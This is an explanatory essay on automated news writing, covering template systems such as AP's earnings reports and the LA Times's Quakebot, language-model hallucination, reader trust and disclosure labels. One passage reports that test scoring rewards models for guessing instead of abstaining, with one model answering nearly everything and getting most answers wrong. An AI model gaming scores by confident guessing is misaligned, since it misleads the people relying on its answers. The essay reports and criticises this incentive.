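# Lessons from automated news writing for honesty and disclosure in language models

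## How software writes news, and what well-placed trust means

Automated journalism is the use of software to write news. Computers were writing weather forecasts in the 1990s, and during the 2010s news organisations began automating stories on other subjects where the information arrives as tables of numbers, such as company profits, ball games and election results. For most of that time the software used templates, which are sentences written in advance by a person, with gaps for the figures. Newsrooms now also use language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, which compose text word by word from patterns in a very large body of writing.

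Diakopoulos (2019), in *Automated Content Production*, names most of the early systems in this timeline.

| Period | Systems |
|---|---|
| 1990s | Weather forecasts |
| 2000s | Bloomberg's alerts for financial traders |
| Before 2011 | StatsMonkey, baseball reports (Northwestern University) |
| 2011 or 2012 | Forbes, company earnings |
| 2014 | The Associated Press, company earnings |
| 2015 | *Le Monde*, French election results |
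| 2016 | Klackspark, Swedish local football; *The Washington Post*, Olympics and US elections |
| 2017 | Yle, *Helsingin Sanomat* and Valtteri, Finnish municipal elections |
| 2023 | CNET, machine drafts checked by editors |
| 2026 | McClatchy, machine drafts checked by editors |

Diakopoulos dates the Forbes system to 2011, while Tow Center's *The State of Automated Journalism in Newsrooms* dates its announcement to 2012. Language models came late to automated news, and Columbia Journalism Review's *Deconstructing stories* found that newsrooms still relied on templates when Google was already pitching publishers a writing tool called Genesis. Text from language models has since become common enough that researchers audited 1,528 American newspapers for it.

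### A match report from a template

Template generation means writing text by filling prewritten sentences with values from a data feed, under fixed rules. Suppose a feed delivers this record of an invented football match:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Home team | Milltown |
| Away team | Harbour |
| Half-time score | 0–2 |
| Final score | 3–2 |
| Milltown goals | Ana Lind, minutes 55, 71 and 88 |
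| Harbour goals | Jo Reed, minutes 12 and 40 |
| Attendance | (empty) |

The software first works out what the figures imply, using rules that someone has to write down even when they are obvious. Tow Center's *How Automated Journalism Works* points out that in baseball, the program needs a rule that the team with the most runs wins, regardless of hits. In this match, the rules yield a winner, Milltown, and two notable events: Milltown trailed by two goals at half-time, and one player scored three times.

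Next the rules determine the angle. Diakopoulos lists some typical angles for sport, including "heroic individual performance" and "came out of a slump". The Milltown system has two that fit this match, a comeback and a hat-trick. Its editors have ranked the comeback higher, so the story opens with the comeback template, "[winner] came from [deficit] goals down to beat [loser] [score]", which becomes "Milltown came from two goals down to beat Harbour 3–2." A second template, for the hat-trick, produces "Ana Lind scored all three Milltown goals, the last of them in the 88th minute." Other rules print a player's full name once and the surname afterwards, turn 88 into "88th", and block a verb that the story has already used. Another rule leaves out the sentence about the crowd if the attendance field is empty. The finished text then goes to the publisher's content management system, which either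 posts it at once or holds it for an editor.

People wrote every sentence before kick-off, except for the values that the software fills in. They also made the editorial judgements in advance, deciding what counts as a comeback and which angle takes priority. This method lets a small team produce many stories. Diakopoulos reports that four writers at RADAR, a British local news project, could produce fifteen templates a week, each of which could generate 250 local versions, for a total of 3,750 stories. Rules that spot events can also alert reporters to unusual matches, as they do at Klackspark. When one girl scored ten goals in a game, a reporter phoned her and wrote one of the site's most-read articles of the week.

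### The same report from a language model

Neural generation means writing text with a language model, one word at a time. Suppose an editor gives the model the Milltown record and asks for a match report. The model uses what it learned in training to compute a probability for every possible next word. The software selects one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats hundreds of times. Most of the report will probably be right, because the probabilities depend on the record as well as the words already written. After "Milltown beat Harbour", for example, the recorded score of 3–2 is far more likely than any other.

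But no rule confines the model to the record. Match reports in its training data often mention a team's recent form, how a goal was scored or the size of the crowd. The model may therefore write that Lind headed the winner, that this was Milltown's third straight victory, or that 4,200 people saw it. None of that is in the record, and the attendance field is empty. The sentences look like ordinary match reporting because the model learned its probabilities from such reports. As *A practical risk framework for large language model use* explains, a language model predicts plausible continuations and does not retrieve verified facts.

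A hallucination is a fluent statement by a language model that is false or unsupported by its source. In *New sources of inaccuracy*, Shao (2025) argues that hallucination differs from human error and deceit because a model has neither beliefs nor any intention to mislead.

Mistakes in the training data explain some hallucinations, but cleaner data would not end them. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a paper from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, proved that next-word training produces falsehoods even when the training text contains no errors. The proof turns writing into a sorting problem. Take all the plausible statements on some matter, V of them valid and E of them false. Any language model can serve as a sorter: count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/E. Then

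error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − V/E − δ

where δ is the gap between the total probability that the model gives to the statements above the cut-off and their true share of the text it learned from. For many facts both subtracted terms are small. A birthday has 364 false dates for each true one, and next-word training itself pushes δ down. So where the sorter has nothing to go on, the writer errs too. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn; birthdays follow none. In a simplified setting the hallucination rate is at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, whereas it will rarely miss a country's capital, which appears again and again. The crowd at Milltown is a fact of the birthday sort.

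This theorem applies to a model that has only been trained to predict the next word. Later training removes many of the errors, and Kalai and colleagues argue that the way tests are scored helps the rest persist. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention, where the system declines to answer because its information is missing or too uncertain. A guess can therefore raise the score but never lower it. On a test of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered nearly everything and got over three-quarters wrong, yet it scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which abstained often and made many fewer errors. If a wrong answer lost three points, guessing would raise the score on average only when the chance of being right was above 75%. Kalai and colleagues want tests to state such penalties in the question.

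Results from real match data are messier than the Milltown example. Sundararajan, Sripada and Reiter (2025), in *Input Matters*, gave two language models the play-by-play logs of 30 NBA basketball games, each in three formats, and marked 3,312 errors in the 180 resulting reports. The models made six to seven errors per 100 words when the log was loosely formatted text, and just over two when it was JSON, a format that puts each item in its own labelled field. Even the JSON rate comes to eight or nine errors in a 400-word report. Some of the marked errors are matters of taste, such as calling a play a "pivotal moment".

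Only about one error in a hundred was an addition that nobody could check against the log (one was "third straight victory"). Far more often, the models misreported what the log did contain. They turned a jump shot into a layup and a 123–123 tie into 130–129, and they credited baskets by a player named Knecht to his famous teammate LeBron James. One model kept adding up players' points after the instructions had told it not to. Both models date from 2024 and each log ran to more than 450 plays, so the error rates are a poor guide to what a current model would do with seven lines about Milltown. The kinds of error are more instructive, because an editor who looks only for invented additions will miss most of the errors in those reports.

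### How the two methods fail

A template system that receives a wrong score will print it in every version of the story. The *Los Angeles Times*'s Quakebot reported earthquakes that had not happened because the official feed listed them. If a field is empty and nobody wrote a rule for that case, the sentence will have a gap. The rules also cover only situations their writers imagined. Diakopoulos gives the hypothetical example of stadium rafters collapsing during a football match, where a template would still report just the result. The Norwegian News Agency worried about such cases when it automated its football coverage, and decided not to publish automated stories about matches in which anything exceptional happened. This rule for abstaining works only if someone has set up a way to detect the exceptions.

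An engineer can at least find the cause of a template error. Either the feed or a rule was wrong, and fixing it corrects all later stories. A language model's hallucination may appear in one match report and not in the next, and no single line of code produced it.

Errors are also harder to spot in a language model's writing. Diakopoulos quotes an earlier machine-learning system's summary of a Formula One article, which begins "Button was denied his 100th race for McLaren" and soon turns into nonsense about who "quizzed" after whom. In 2019 that sort of prose was a reason for news agencies to stay with templates. Language models have since become fluent, so clumsy prose no longer warns readers of mistakes, and a sentence with a false attendance figure reads as well as the true ones around it.

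Researchers disagree about whether language models will always hallucinate. Shao calls hallucination "structurally inevitable", while OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that it isn't, because a model can abstain when uncertain. OpenAI is right that a model makes no false claims when it declines to answer, but a newspaper that asks for a match report still needs the report. Abstaining can also lose correct answers. When Kalai and colleagues had four leading models answer each question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed, the models gave fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones.

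### Calibrated trust and truth discernment

Readers cannot check most of what they read. In *Trust in Automation*, a review of how people rely on machines, Lee and See (2004) observe that people rely on trust when fully understanding a system is impractical. Too much trust can lead to what they call misuse, relying on automation when one should not, and too little can lead to disuse, rejecting what automation can do.

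Calibrated trust is trust that matches how often a kind of text is right. If 70 of a source's 100 claims are right, a reader who believes 90 of them trusts it too much and accepts at least 20 false claims, while a reader who believes 40 trusts it too little and rejects at least 30 true ones. The philosopher O'Neill, in *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'*, describes the aim as "intelligently placed and intelligently refused trust". On that view, a campaign to raise or lower trust in AI-written news has no merit until someone knows how often the news is right. The kind of text also matters, because years of accurate earnings reports written from templates are no evidence that a language model's account of a council meeting is accurate, even if a newspaper calls both automated.

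A reader can believe the right proportion of claims and still believe the wrong ones. Suppose 70 of the 100 claims are true, and a reader believes 70 picked at random. On average, the reader will believe 49 truths and 21 falsehoods and reject the other 21 truths, making 42 mistakes. Believing everything would have produced only 30. Knowing the overall rate helps a reader decide when to check a claim before acting on it, but doesn't help them tell which claims are true.

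Researchers measure well-placed trust as truth discernment, which is average belief in true items minus average belief in false items. Guay, Berinsky and colleagues (2023), in *How to Think About Whether Misinformation Interventions Work*, recommend it as the main measure for any attempt to protect readers from falsehood. Suppose readers without any label rate true articles at 70 out of 100 for believability and false ones at 40, so discernment is 30. If a label saying that AI wrote each article lowers those ratings to 60 and 30, readers trust the articles less, but discernment is still 30. Researchers who asked only about the false articles would see belief fall and report that the label worked, even though readers were no better at telling true articles from false ones.

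In an experiment reported in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, an AI label lowered readers' ratings of headlines by 0.17 points on a six-point scale, with about the same effect on true headlines as on false ones. In *Source-credibility information and social norms improve truth discernment*, badges showing how credible a source was increased belief in true claims and reduced belief in false ones. This difference is not surprising, because readers can learn how reliable a source is from a credibility badge but have to guess what an AI label implies about reliability.

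Readers are mostly not gullible, which makes a general drop in belief more of a concern. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, pooled experiments with 194,438 participants in 40 countries and found that people rated true news well above false news, but were somewhat better at rejecting false news than at accepting true news. The false items were stories that fact-checkers had singled out, and false news tends to be more sensational and surprising than true news. A wrong attendance figure lacks these signs, so readers' good record with false headlines is weak evidence that they would catch a hallucination.

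A label that lowers belief evenly can still help. If readers believe 90 claims in 100 from the source that gets 70 right, they would be better calibrated if they believed 70. And if labelled articles are wrong more often than unlabelled ones, extra doubt about the labelled ones improves discernment across the whole newspaper, even though readers get no better at finding the bad articles among them. Both arguments depend on an error rate, which a label does not provide. Guay and colleagues add that their simple subtraction treats the harm of believing a falsehood as equal to the benefit of believing a truth. Researchers who weigh the two differently should say so before running the experiment.

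### Accuracy, disclosure and responsibility

Disputes about AI in newsrooms keep raising three questions: whether the text is accurate, whether readers know how it was made, and who is responsible for it. Answering one does not answer the others. A template story can get every figure right without disclosing its origin, and an article can be entirely false despite a prominent label. *Data-Driven News Generation for Automated Journalism*, by Leppänen, Munezero and colleagues, lists transparency and accuracy as separate requirements for a system to report Finnish elections.

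Disclosure is any statement that tells readers how a news organisation used AI. A label is a disclosure on one article, such as a line at its top or foot. A general policy, usually on its own page, describes what uses of AI the organisation permits. Readers can learn from it that AI may have contributed to some articles, but not whether it contributed to a particular one. A byline, by contrast, is the line that names an article's author. It gives the declared source, meaning who readers are told wrote the text, which can differ from the actual source, meaning who or what wrote it.

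In OpenNews' *Choose Your Own Mad Libs*, a reporter describes using templates to draft more than a million words in a month under a personal byline. That byline seems defensible, since a person writes the template's sentences and the software fills in the numbers. If a language model generates the article, the person named in the byline may have written none of it.

Editorial responsibility means that a named person or organisation answers, legally or professionally, for what they publish, regardless of who wrote it. Diakopoulos discusses American defamation law, under which a public figure must show that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. A private individual has to show only negligence. For a publisher of automated text, that might include failing to clean the data or check the output.

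## Template stories: the Associated Press's earnings reports and the Los Angeles Times's Quakebot

The Associated Press (AP), an American news agency, has used software to write news stories about company earnings since July 2014. Public companies in the United States announce their profit and revenue every quarter, and investors compare the figures with analysts' predictions. AP's reporters used to write about 300 of these stories a quarter. Poynter (2014), the news site of an American journalism institute, reported that the agency expected to produce 4,400 a quarter with the software, most of which nobody at AP would otherwise have written.

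By early 2015 the number had reached 3,000, according to White's *Automated earnings stories multiply*, an interview on AP's site with Philana Patterson, the editor overseeing the project. Patterson estimated that the software had freed about 20% of the time staff used to spend on earnings reports. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017) put the number of companies covered each quarter at more than 4,000.

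Zacks Investment Research supplies the Associated Press with the figures for its earnings reports, including the average of analysts' forecasts for each company. Wordsmith, a program made by Automated Insights of Durham, North Carolina, writes the text.

### Ten years of the same sentences

The system still runs. In July 2026 the Associated Press (2026) reported that Netflix had made a second-quarter profit of $3.4 billion, or 80 cents per share. The next sentence was "The results topped Wall Street expectations", because the 12 analysts Zacks surveyed had expected 79 cents on average. The same frame appears in the Associated Press's *Netflix* (2026), from January; *Analog Devices* (2025), about a chip maker; and *Netflix beats 2Q profit forecasts*, from July 2016.

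| Report | Profit per share | Average forecast | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netflix, July 2016 | 9 cents | 2 cents | "exceeded" |
| Analog Devices, August 2025 | $2.05 | $1.93 | "exceeded" |
| Netflix, January 2026 | 56 cents | 55 cents | "beat" |
| Netflix, July 2026 | 80 cents | 79 cents | "topped" |

The verb varies, presumably so that the stories do not all read alike, but it doesn't reflect the size of the margin. In 2016 a profit of more than four times the forecast "exceeded" expectations, and in 2026 a profit one cent above the forecast "topped" them. The comparison of revenue is just as literal. In the July 2026 report, Netflix's revenue of $12.56 billion "did not meet Street forecasts" of $12.57 billion, a gap of less than 0.1% that a reporter might well have called a match. Such a report can get every figure right and still give the reader little sense of which ones matter.

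On the website of WTOP, a Washington radio station, the January and July 2026 Netflix reports both begin with the dateline "LOS GATOS, Calif. (AP)" printed twice. The error may come from AP's software or the station's.

### The months of checking and the line at the foot

From July to October 2014, people read every automated story before it went out, according to The Verge's *AP's ‘robot journalists’ are writing their own stories now*. After that, the reports went straight to the agency's customers without anyone checking them first. Patterson told White that testing had turned up "a fair number of errors" and that AP had worked with Zacks and Automated Insights to stop each kind from recurring. By early 2015, Patterson said, mistakes were rare, and almost the only remaining cause was a wrong number entered at the start.

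The checkers were therefore testing the rules as much as the stories. Once a rule had produced a few hundred correct sentences, an editor would learn little about it from reading a hundred more. But the checkers could not test how the rules handled situations that did not arise during the three months, and the system's best-known error came from one of those.

AP's automated reports carried no reporter's byline. Instead, a label at the foot read "This story was generated automatically by Automated Insights", followed by a link and the words "using data from Zacks Investment Research" (Poynter, 2015). A second link led to Zacks's full report on the company. By July 2016 AP had dropped the word "automatically", and the 2026 reports use the shorter version. The shorter label is slightly worse because a reader who has never heard of Automated Insights could take it for a firm that employs writers,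 although the name is a hint and AP's link led to an explanation of how the system worked.

AP sells its stories to newspapers and websites, so whether readers saw the links depended partly on those outlets. The only detail about this in White's interview is that AP had "encouraged" them to pass the links on.

AP's label is more informative than many that newsrooms have since attached to AI-written text, because it identifies who generated the text and who supplied the figures. A reader who doubts a figure knows where to check it. But readers can't tell from the label that nobody read the story before publication, or how often such stories are wrong.

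### Fewer errors than reporters?

AP has said more than once that the software makes fewer mistakes than its reporters did. In White's interview, Patterson spoke of "far fewer errors", and Automated Insights used the same phrase in a press release that Poynter reprinted. AP's Marconi told AdExchanger, an advertising trade publication, of "a reduction in error rate". These statements all come from the organisations that built or bought the system, and none includes a figure.

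Without figures, it isn't clear whether "fewer" refers to the error rate or the total number of errors. Suppose that reporters had made an error in one story out of 100 and the software in one out of 1,000. The error rate would have fallen by 90%, but the reporters' 300 stories a quarter and the software's 3,000 would both have contained three errors.

The automated stories also left out explanations that a reporter might get wrong, such as why profits fell, so some of the improvement may have come from saying less. AP's claim is still plausible, because people easily make mistakes when copying thousands of figures by hand, but it is too vague for anyone to judge from it how much to trust the automated stories.

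### The Netflix report of July 2015

On 15 July 2015 Netflix announced a quarterly profit of $26.3 million, or 6 cents per share. Analysts had expected about 4 cents, and the share price rose by around 10% in after-hours trading. AP's automated story was headlined "Netflix earnings miss Wall Street forecasts". The story had compared the 6 cents with a forecast of 32 cents, according to Splinter's *Did a robot reporter screw up the AP's Netflix earnings story?* Business Insider's *Humans* noted that the same story also falsely said Netflix shares "have decreased 71% since the beginning of the year".

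Netflix had just split its stock seven for one, so an investor who had held one share now held seven, each worth a seventh as much. Per-share figures from before the split had to be divided by seven before they could be compared with later ones. Netflix shares stood at around $700 on the Tuesday and about $98 on the Wednesday, when the company reported its earnings.

Adjusting for the split puts both statements right:

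- 32 cents ÷ 7 ≈ 4.6 cents, so a profit of 6 cents beat the forecast.
- A fall of 71% leaves a price at 0.29 of its January level, and 0.29 × 7 = 2.03, so the shares had really risen by about 103%.

The second result agrees with Business Insider, which wrote that the shares had more than doubled that year. Fortune (2015) did the first calculation in the other direction, converting 6 cents to 42 cents before the split, against a forecast of 28 cents in the figures it used. Lou Ferrara, the AP vice president in charge of business news, told Splinter that day that the agency did not yet know the source of the error. Still, it is hard to think of anything but the split that would make both a profit forecast and a share price wrong by a factor of seven.

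AP knew about the split. Three weeks earlier, its *Netflix to execute 7-for-1 stock split next month* (2015) had given the date and explained that the price would drop sharply. But the earnings software worked only from the numbers in its feed, and it had no rule to divide the earlier per-share figure by the split ratio when a company had split its stock between the two dates being compared. A feed that adjusted its own old figures would have worked just as well.

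Ferrara said that if the software had taken in wrong numbers, this was "no different than when a human makes an error". The comparison is partly fair, since a person and a program both made mistakes about the same stock split on the same day. AP's reporter-written story about the results, Liedtke's *Correction*, had the earnings right but originally placed the split in the wrong week. But the two mistakes did very different damage. A reporter who misdates a split still knows what it does to a share price, whereas the software turned one of the company's better quarters into a bad one, in sentences that would have looked normal to anyone who had not seen the news elsewhere.

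The corrections differed too. AP reissued the reporter's story with "Correction" in the headline and specified the error in the opening paragraph. For the automated story, Splinter reports only that the text had since changed on most sites, including those of CNBC and the *Los Angeles Times*. If those sites added no notice, these were silent edits, and someone who had sold shares because of the first version could not have learned from the page that it was false.

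The label helped in this case. CNBC's copy of the story carried it, so Splinter's reporter could tell the same day that software had written the report, and could guess that the feed still held forecasts from before the split.

AP kept using the share-price sentence that had failed. It appears in the 2016 Netflix report and, nine years later, in the one on Analog Devices. The profit comparison was tested again when Netflix split its stock ten for one, with trading on the new basis from 17 November 2025 (Netflix, 2025). The automated report of January 2026 correctly compared 56 cents with a forecast of 55 cents; a forecast from before the split would have been about $5.50. This test was easier than the one in 2015 because analysts had had two months to restate their forecasts instead of a day. Neither of the 2026 Netflix reports contains the share-price sentence. AP may now have a rule that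 omits it after a split, or the reason may have nothing to do with splits.

### What the stories did to trading

Three accounting researchers, Elizabeth Blankespoor, Ed deHaan and Christina Zhu, used AP's system to find out whether news coverage by itself changes how people trade. This is normally hard to study because journalists write about companies when something interesting is happening, which makes people trade anyway. AP's software wrote about companies whether or not anything interesting had happened. Its stories also contained only what the company had already announced, so any effect had to come from spreading the information and putting it into plain sentences.

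Foster School of Business' *I, Robot Journalist* describes the design as a comparison of companies before and after AP's software began to cover them. AP added companies in stages, so the researchers could compare newly covered companies with ones not yet covered. Suppose trading in a company's shares after its earnings announcement rises from 100,000 shares to 115,000 in the quarter when AP adds it, while trading in a similar company that AP has not yet added rises from 100,000 to 105,000. The second company's increase suggests that trading in the first would have risen by about 5,000 shares without the story, so the estimated effect of coverage is the remaining 10,000 shares.

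The automated stories increased trading and liquidity, the ease of buying or selling a share without moving its price. The researchers thought the increase probably came from private individuals rather than professional investors, who tend to have the figures already. They found no sign that share prices adjusted to the earnings news any faster or more slowly.

People evidently acted on what the software wrote, or at least paid attention to companies because of it. The study measured the effect of the average story but did not check the stories for accuracy, so it doesn't show whether people were right to do so. Errors are more serious when people act on the stories, because private investors who trade on a short report are the people least likely to check it against the company's own announcement.

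### How an earthquake alert became a story

The *Los Angeles Times* has used a program called Quakebot to write earthquake reports since 2014. Gizmodo Australia (2017) reported that it covered hundreds of earthquakes in its first three years. Business Insider noted that in March 2014 the program wrote the newspaper's first account of a magnitude 4.7 earthquake a few miles from the Westwood district of Los Angeles.

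The US Geological Survey (USGS), the federal agency that monitors earthquakes, sends out automatic alerts giving the size, place and time of each one, and Quakebot uses them to fill in its template. A spokesperson for the newspaper told iMediaEthics (2017), a site that covers journalistic ethics, that an editor reviews each post before publication and that the posts rely on the USGS alone. The program "actually gets its own byline", according to LAist, a local news site, so readers knew that a program had written the text. Later Quakebot posts also end with a note that a computer application generated the story and that an editor reviewed it, whereas AP's label leaves out the editor's review.

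### The earthquake of 1925

According to TheWrap (2017), the USGS sent out a false alert at about 4:51 p.m. on Wednesday 21 June 2017 for a magnitude 6.8 earthquake in the sea near Santa Barbara. An earthquake of that size would have been slightly stronger than the 1994 Northridge earthquake in Los Angeles. Quakebot wrote a story about it, and the *Los Angeles Times* tweeted the news. Dalton (2017) reported for the AP in *Fake quake* that worried messages were spreading on Twitter, but none came from anyone who had felt the ground move.

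The earthquake had actually happened on 29 June 1925, when it killed 13 people in Santa Barbara. Seismologists had complained that some historical records placed earthquakes as much as 10 kilometres from their true locations, according to Gizmodo Australia, and a staff member at the California Institute of Technology was correcting the location of this one. As iMediaEthics explains, saving the new details in the USGS database accidentally set off an email alert, as though the earthquake had just been detected.

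Such revisions are ordinary scientific work. *A proposed rupture scenario for the 1925 Mw 6.5 Santa Barbara, California* (2018) reexamined the damage at 239 places and proposed a lower magnitude for the same earthquake. A changed record in an earthquake database may therefore describe an event from this minute or from the last century, and software that turns such changes into news must distinguish between them.

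According to Anchorage Daily News (2017), the USGS announced on Twitter shortly after the alert that there had been no earthquake. Within half an hour it had posted a statement about the software fault on its website, and it emailed a correction about an hour after the first email. The correction therefore reached the agency's Twitter followers well before it reached people or programs that relied on the emails.

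The *Los Angeles Times* seems not to have waited that long. CBS News' *USGS Embarrassed By Fake Quake Report* says that the newspaper "quickly had to retract" the story, but doesn't give a time. In tweets reproduced by TheWrap, the newspaper said that it had deleted an automated tweet about a 6.8 earthquake and that the earthquake "happened in 1925". It explained that an algorithm called Quakebot writes stories from USGS alerts, and that the alert had been wrong. This was a better correction than AP's customers gave readers of the Netflix story, because it told people what the newspaper had published, what was false about it and how the mistake had happened.

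The newspaper's spokesperson said that an editor reviews every post, but the newspaper described the first message as automated in a tweet. The tweet may have gone out without the review that the story got, or an editor may have approved the story within moments because a large earthquake seemed to be under way. Review was unlikely to help much in either case, because an editor whose only source was the alert could check only whether the story matched it, which it did.

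One thing in the alert should have stopped it all the same. CBS News' *False Alarm* (2017) reports that the email gave the date of the earthquake as 29 June 2025, eight years in the future. A BBC report, *California earthquake alarm sounded* (2017), says that few news organisations reacted to the alert for that very reason. Their staff looked at the date. Quakebot could have made the same check with one line of arithmetic:

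0 ≤ (time now − time of earthquake) ≤ limit

The limit might be an hour. For the alert of 21 June 2017, the middle term, the earthquake's age, is minus eight years and eight days, which fails the left-hand condition. If the alert had given the true year, the age would have been nearly 92 years, which would have failed the right-hand condition. Both conditions are necessary. A programmer who thought only of stale news might test only whether an earthquake was less than an hour old, and an earthquake dated in the future would pass that test because its age is negative.

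A date check would not catch every false alarm. CBS News describes false alerts from the USGS as fairly common, though seldom about such a large earthquake or such a populated area. Big earthquakes often set off mistaken reports of small ones far away, and those reports carry the correct date. The USGS usually withdraws false alerts quickly, so a newspaper could avoid publishing most of them by waiting a few minutes, or by holding any alert that no seismologist had reviewed, as was the case here. But it would then be slower to report real earthquakes, when readers most want the news immediately. How long to wait is an editorial decision, even if it is written into the program.

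### The mascots of Ohio

In August 2023 *The Columbus Dispatch*, an Ohio newspaper owned by the Gannett chain, published automated reports of high-school games. One report, about a boys' soccer match, said that the Worthington Christian WINNING_TEAM_MASCOT had defeated the Westerville North LOSING_TEAM_MASCOT by two goals to one. The template had a field for each team's nickname, but the software had no nicknames to insert, so it printed the field names instead. Screenshots spread widely, and Gannett paused its use of the software, which was supplied by a company called LedeAI.

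A rule like the one for Milltown's missing attendance figure would have been enough. So would a search of the finished text for capital letters joined by underscores, which rarely occur in ordinary prose.

This error was harmless because the score was there and the fault was plain to every reader, so nobody could have been misinformed. Yet it embarrassed Gannett far more than a wrong score would have, even though a wrong score would have been worse for anyone relying on the report. People ridicule the errors they can see, so a publisher that judged its software by complaints would fix the mascot errors but might never learn about wrong scores.

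### One label, one fix

AP could put the same disclosure line under every earnings report because software produced them all the same way from the same supplier's data. The line was as accurate for the flawed Netflix story as for the thousands of reports without errors. Nobody had to decide how much of each article the software had generated. That decision becomes difficult once an editor starts rewriting a language model's draft.

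The narrow subject also makes checking manageable. An earnings report contains perhaps ten figures, and anyone with the company's announcement can check them in a few minutes. When a figure is wrong, the mistake usually has a single cause. Both false statements about Netflix, for example, came from the same factor of seven, and one fix covers every later stock split.

The repair does not correct stories that have already been published. According to the Foster School of Business, AP's automated reports appear on outlets including Yahoo Finance, CNBC, the *Huffington Post* and *Investor's Business Daily*, and each holds its own copy. Splinter wrote that the Netflix story had changed on "most sites", which implied that some still carried the original version.

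Someone also has to notice the error. Other outlets had reported Netflix's results correctly within hours, and anyone in Santa Barbara could tell that the reported earthquake hadn't just happened. Most companies in AP's system get far less attention than Netflix, and many had no press coverage before the software began writing about them. If one of those had split its stock the day before announcing its results, the same false headline could have appeared with no other story to contradict it. Until October 2014 an AP editor might have caught the error, but after that the person most likely to notice was an employee of the company.

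## What readers think when the byline names a machine

The Associated Press disclosed in a line at the foot of its earnings reports that software had written them. In 2014, the year those reports began, researchers started to test how knowing this affects people's opinion of a story. A program's story usually differs from a reporter's in both wording and byline, so if readers prefer the reporter's story, either difference could be the reason.

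In the 2014 study that began this line of research, Christer Clerwall gave 46 Swedish students of media and communication an unsigned report on an American football game, written by either a journalist or a program. The students rated the program's report slightly higher for credibility and the journalist's slightly higher for readability, and they could not tell which they had read. With so few students, differences that small could easily be chance. In the same year, van der Kaa and Krahmer showed 232 Dutch speakers the same computer-written article with a byline that named either a computer or a journalist. Ordinary readers rated it about the same either way, but the 64 journalists in the sample trusted it more when they thought a journalist had written it.

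### Crossing actual source with declared source

In *Readers' perception of computer-generated news*, Graefe, Haim and colleagues (2016) varied both the actual source of an article and the source named in its byline. In December 2014 they showed 986 members of a German online panel two articles each, one about a second-division football match and one about a carmaker's share price. Each article had a version written by a journalist and a version generated by software, and either version could carry a byline naming a journalist or an algorithm. With two topics, this made a 2 × 2 × 2 design, in which about half of the bylines were false.

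The software versions came from an institute of Fraunhofer, a German research organisation. The institute's program was already writing reports for a financial website. The journalists' versions came from a popular sports site and the online edition of an investors' magazine. Graefe and colleagues removed the pictures and changed nothing else. They also asked nine master's students to pick out the computer-written articles, and the students were right about half the time, roughly what they would have achieved by guessing.

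Participants rated each article from 1 to 5 on twelve adjectives. Four of these made up credibility (accurate, trustworthy, fair, reliable), four made up readability (entertaining, interesting, vivid, well written) and four made up journalistic expertise (coherent, concise, comprehensive, descriptive). The average ratings were:

| Topic | Actual source | Declared source | Credibility | Readability | Expertise |
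|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Football | Journalist | Journalist | 3.8 | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| Football | Journalist | Algorithm | 3.6 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| Football | Software | Journalist | 3.9 | 2.4 | 3.6 |
| Football | Software | Algorithm | 3.9 | 2.1 | 3.6 |
| Finance | Journalist | Journalist | 3.3 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Finance | Journalist | Algorithm | 3.1 | 2.6 | 3.1 |
| Finance | Software | Journalist | 3.7 | 2.5 | 3.2 |
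| Finance | Software | Algorithm | 3.7 | 2.3 | 3.1 |

Take the readability of the football articles. The effect of the declared source is the difference that the byline makes to the same text:

- Journalist's text: 3.0 − 2.8 = 0.2
- Software's text: 2.4 − 2.1 = 0.3
- Average: 0.25

The effect of the actual source is the difference that the text makes under the same byline:

- Byline naming a journalist: 3.0 − 2.4 = 0.6
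- Byline naming an algorithm: 2.8 − 2.1 = 0.7
- Average: 0.65

So the text made more than twice as much difference as the byline. For credibility, the same calculations give 0.1 for the byline and −0.2 for the text. The negative value means participants found the software's article more credible than the journalist's.

Across both topics, Graefe and colleagues report the size of each effect as a correlation, r. Squaring r gives roughly the share of the variation in ratings that the effect explains. For the actual source of the article, r was 0.27 for readability, 0.20 for credibility and 0.10 for expertise. For the source named in the byline, r was 0.11 for readability and 0.05 for credibility, and the effect on expertise was too small to distinguish from chance. The actual source thus explains about 7% of the variation in readability ratings, while the byline explains about 1% of that variation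 and about 0.25% of the variation in credibility ratings.

Graefe and colleagues conclude that participants always rated articles higher when the byline named a journalist, whoever had written them. That is true of the averages over both topics, but the journalist's finance article scored 3.0 for expertise when credited to a journalist and 3.1 when credited to software. The software's articles also had the same credibility under either byline, to one decimal place. The human byline seems to have made only the human-written articles more credible, although the difference between the two kinds of text was small enough to be due to chance.

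The false bylines made it possible to test van der Kaa and Krahmer's idea that readers expect little of a machine and are pleasantly surprised. If so, a journalist's article should do better when readers think a machine wrote it, but on average it did worse.

The experiment is much better evidence about bylines than about software. Participants saw the same words under both bylines, so only the byline could explain the difference. But the experiment compared software-written and human-written texts using just one pair of football reports and one pair of finance reports, and a different program or reporter could have changed the result.

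### Why truthful bylines can give the opposite answer

Graefe and Bohlken (2020), in *Automated Journalism*, pooled 12 studies with 4,473 participants. They express each difference as d, the gap between two average ratings divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual ratings vary. A positive d means readers preferred human-written news.

| | All comparisons | Experimental | Descriptive |
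|---|---|---|---|
| Credibility | 0.0 | 0.3 | −0.5 |
| Quality | 0.5 | 0.8 | −0.6 |
| Readability | 2.8 | 2.6 | 5.1 |

Overall, readers saw no difference in credibility, a human advantage in quality that Graefe and Bohlken call small, and a large human advantage in readability. But for credibility and quality, experimental and descriptive comparisons gave opposite results. An experimental comparison changes only the byline or only the text. A descriptive comparison compares a journalist's article with a program's, each under its true byline, so both byline and text differ.

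The football ratings show how this can hide an effect. A descriptive comparison would use only the two rows with true bylines. For credibility, these give 3.8 − 3.9 = −0.1, which is the sum of the text effect (−0.2) and the byline effect (0.1). The machine byline lowered credibility, but participants rated the software's text higher, so a reader who saw only those two rows would conclude that naming the machine does not reduce credibility.

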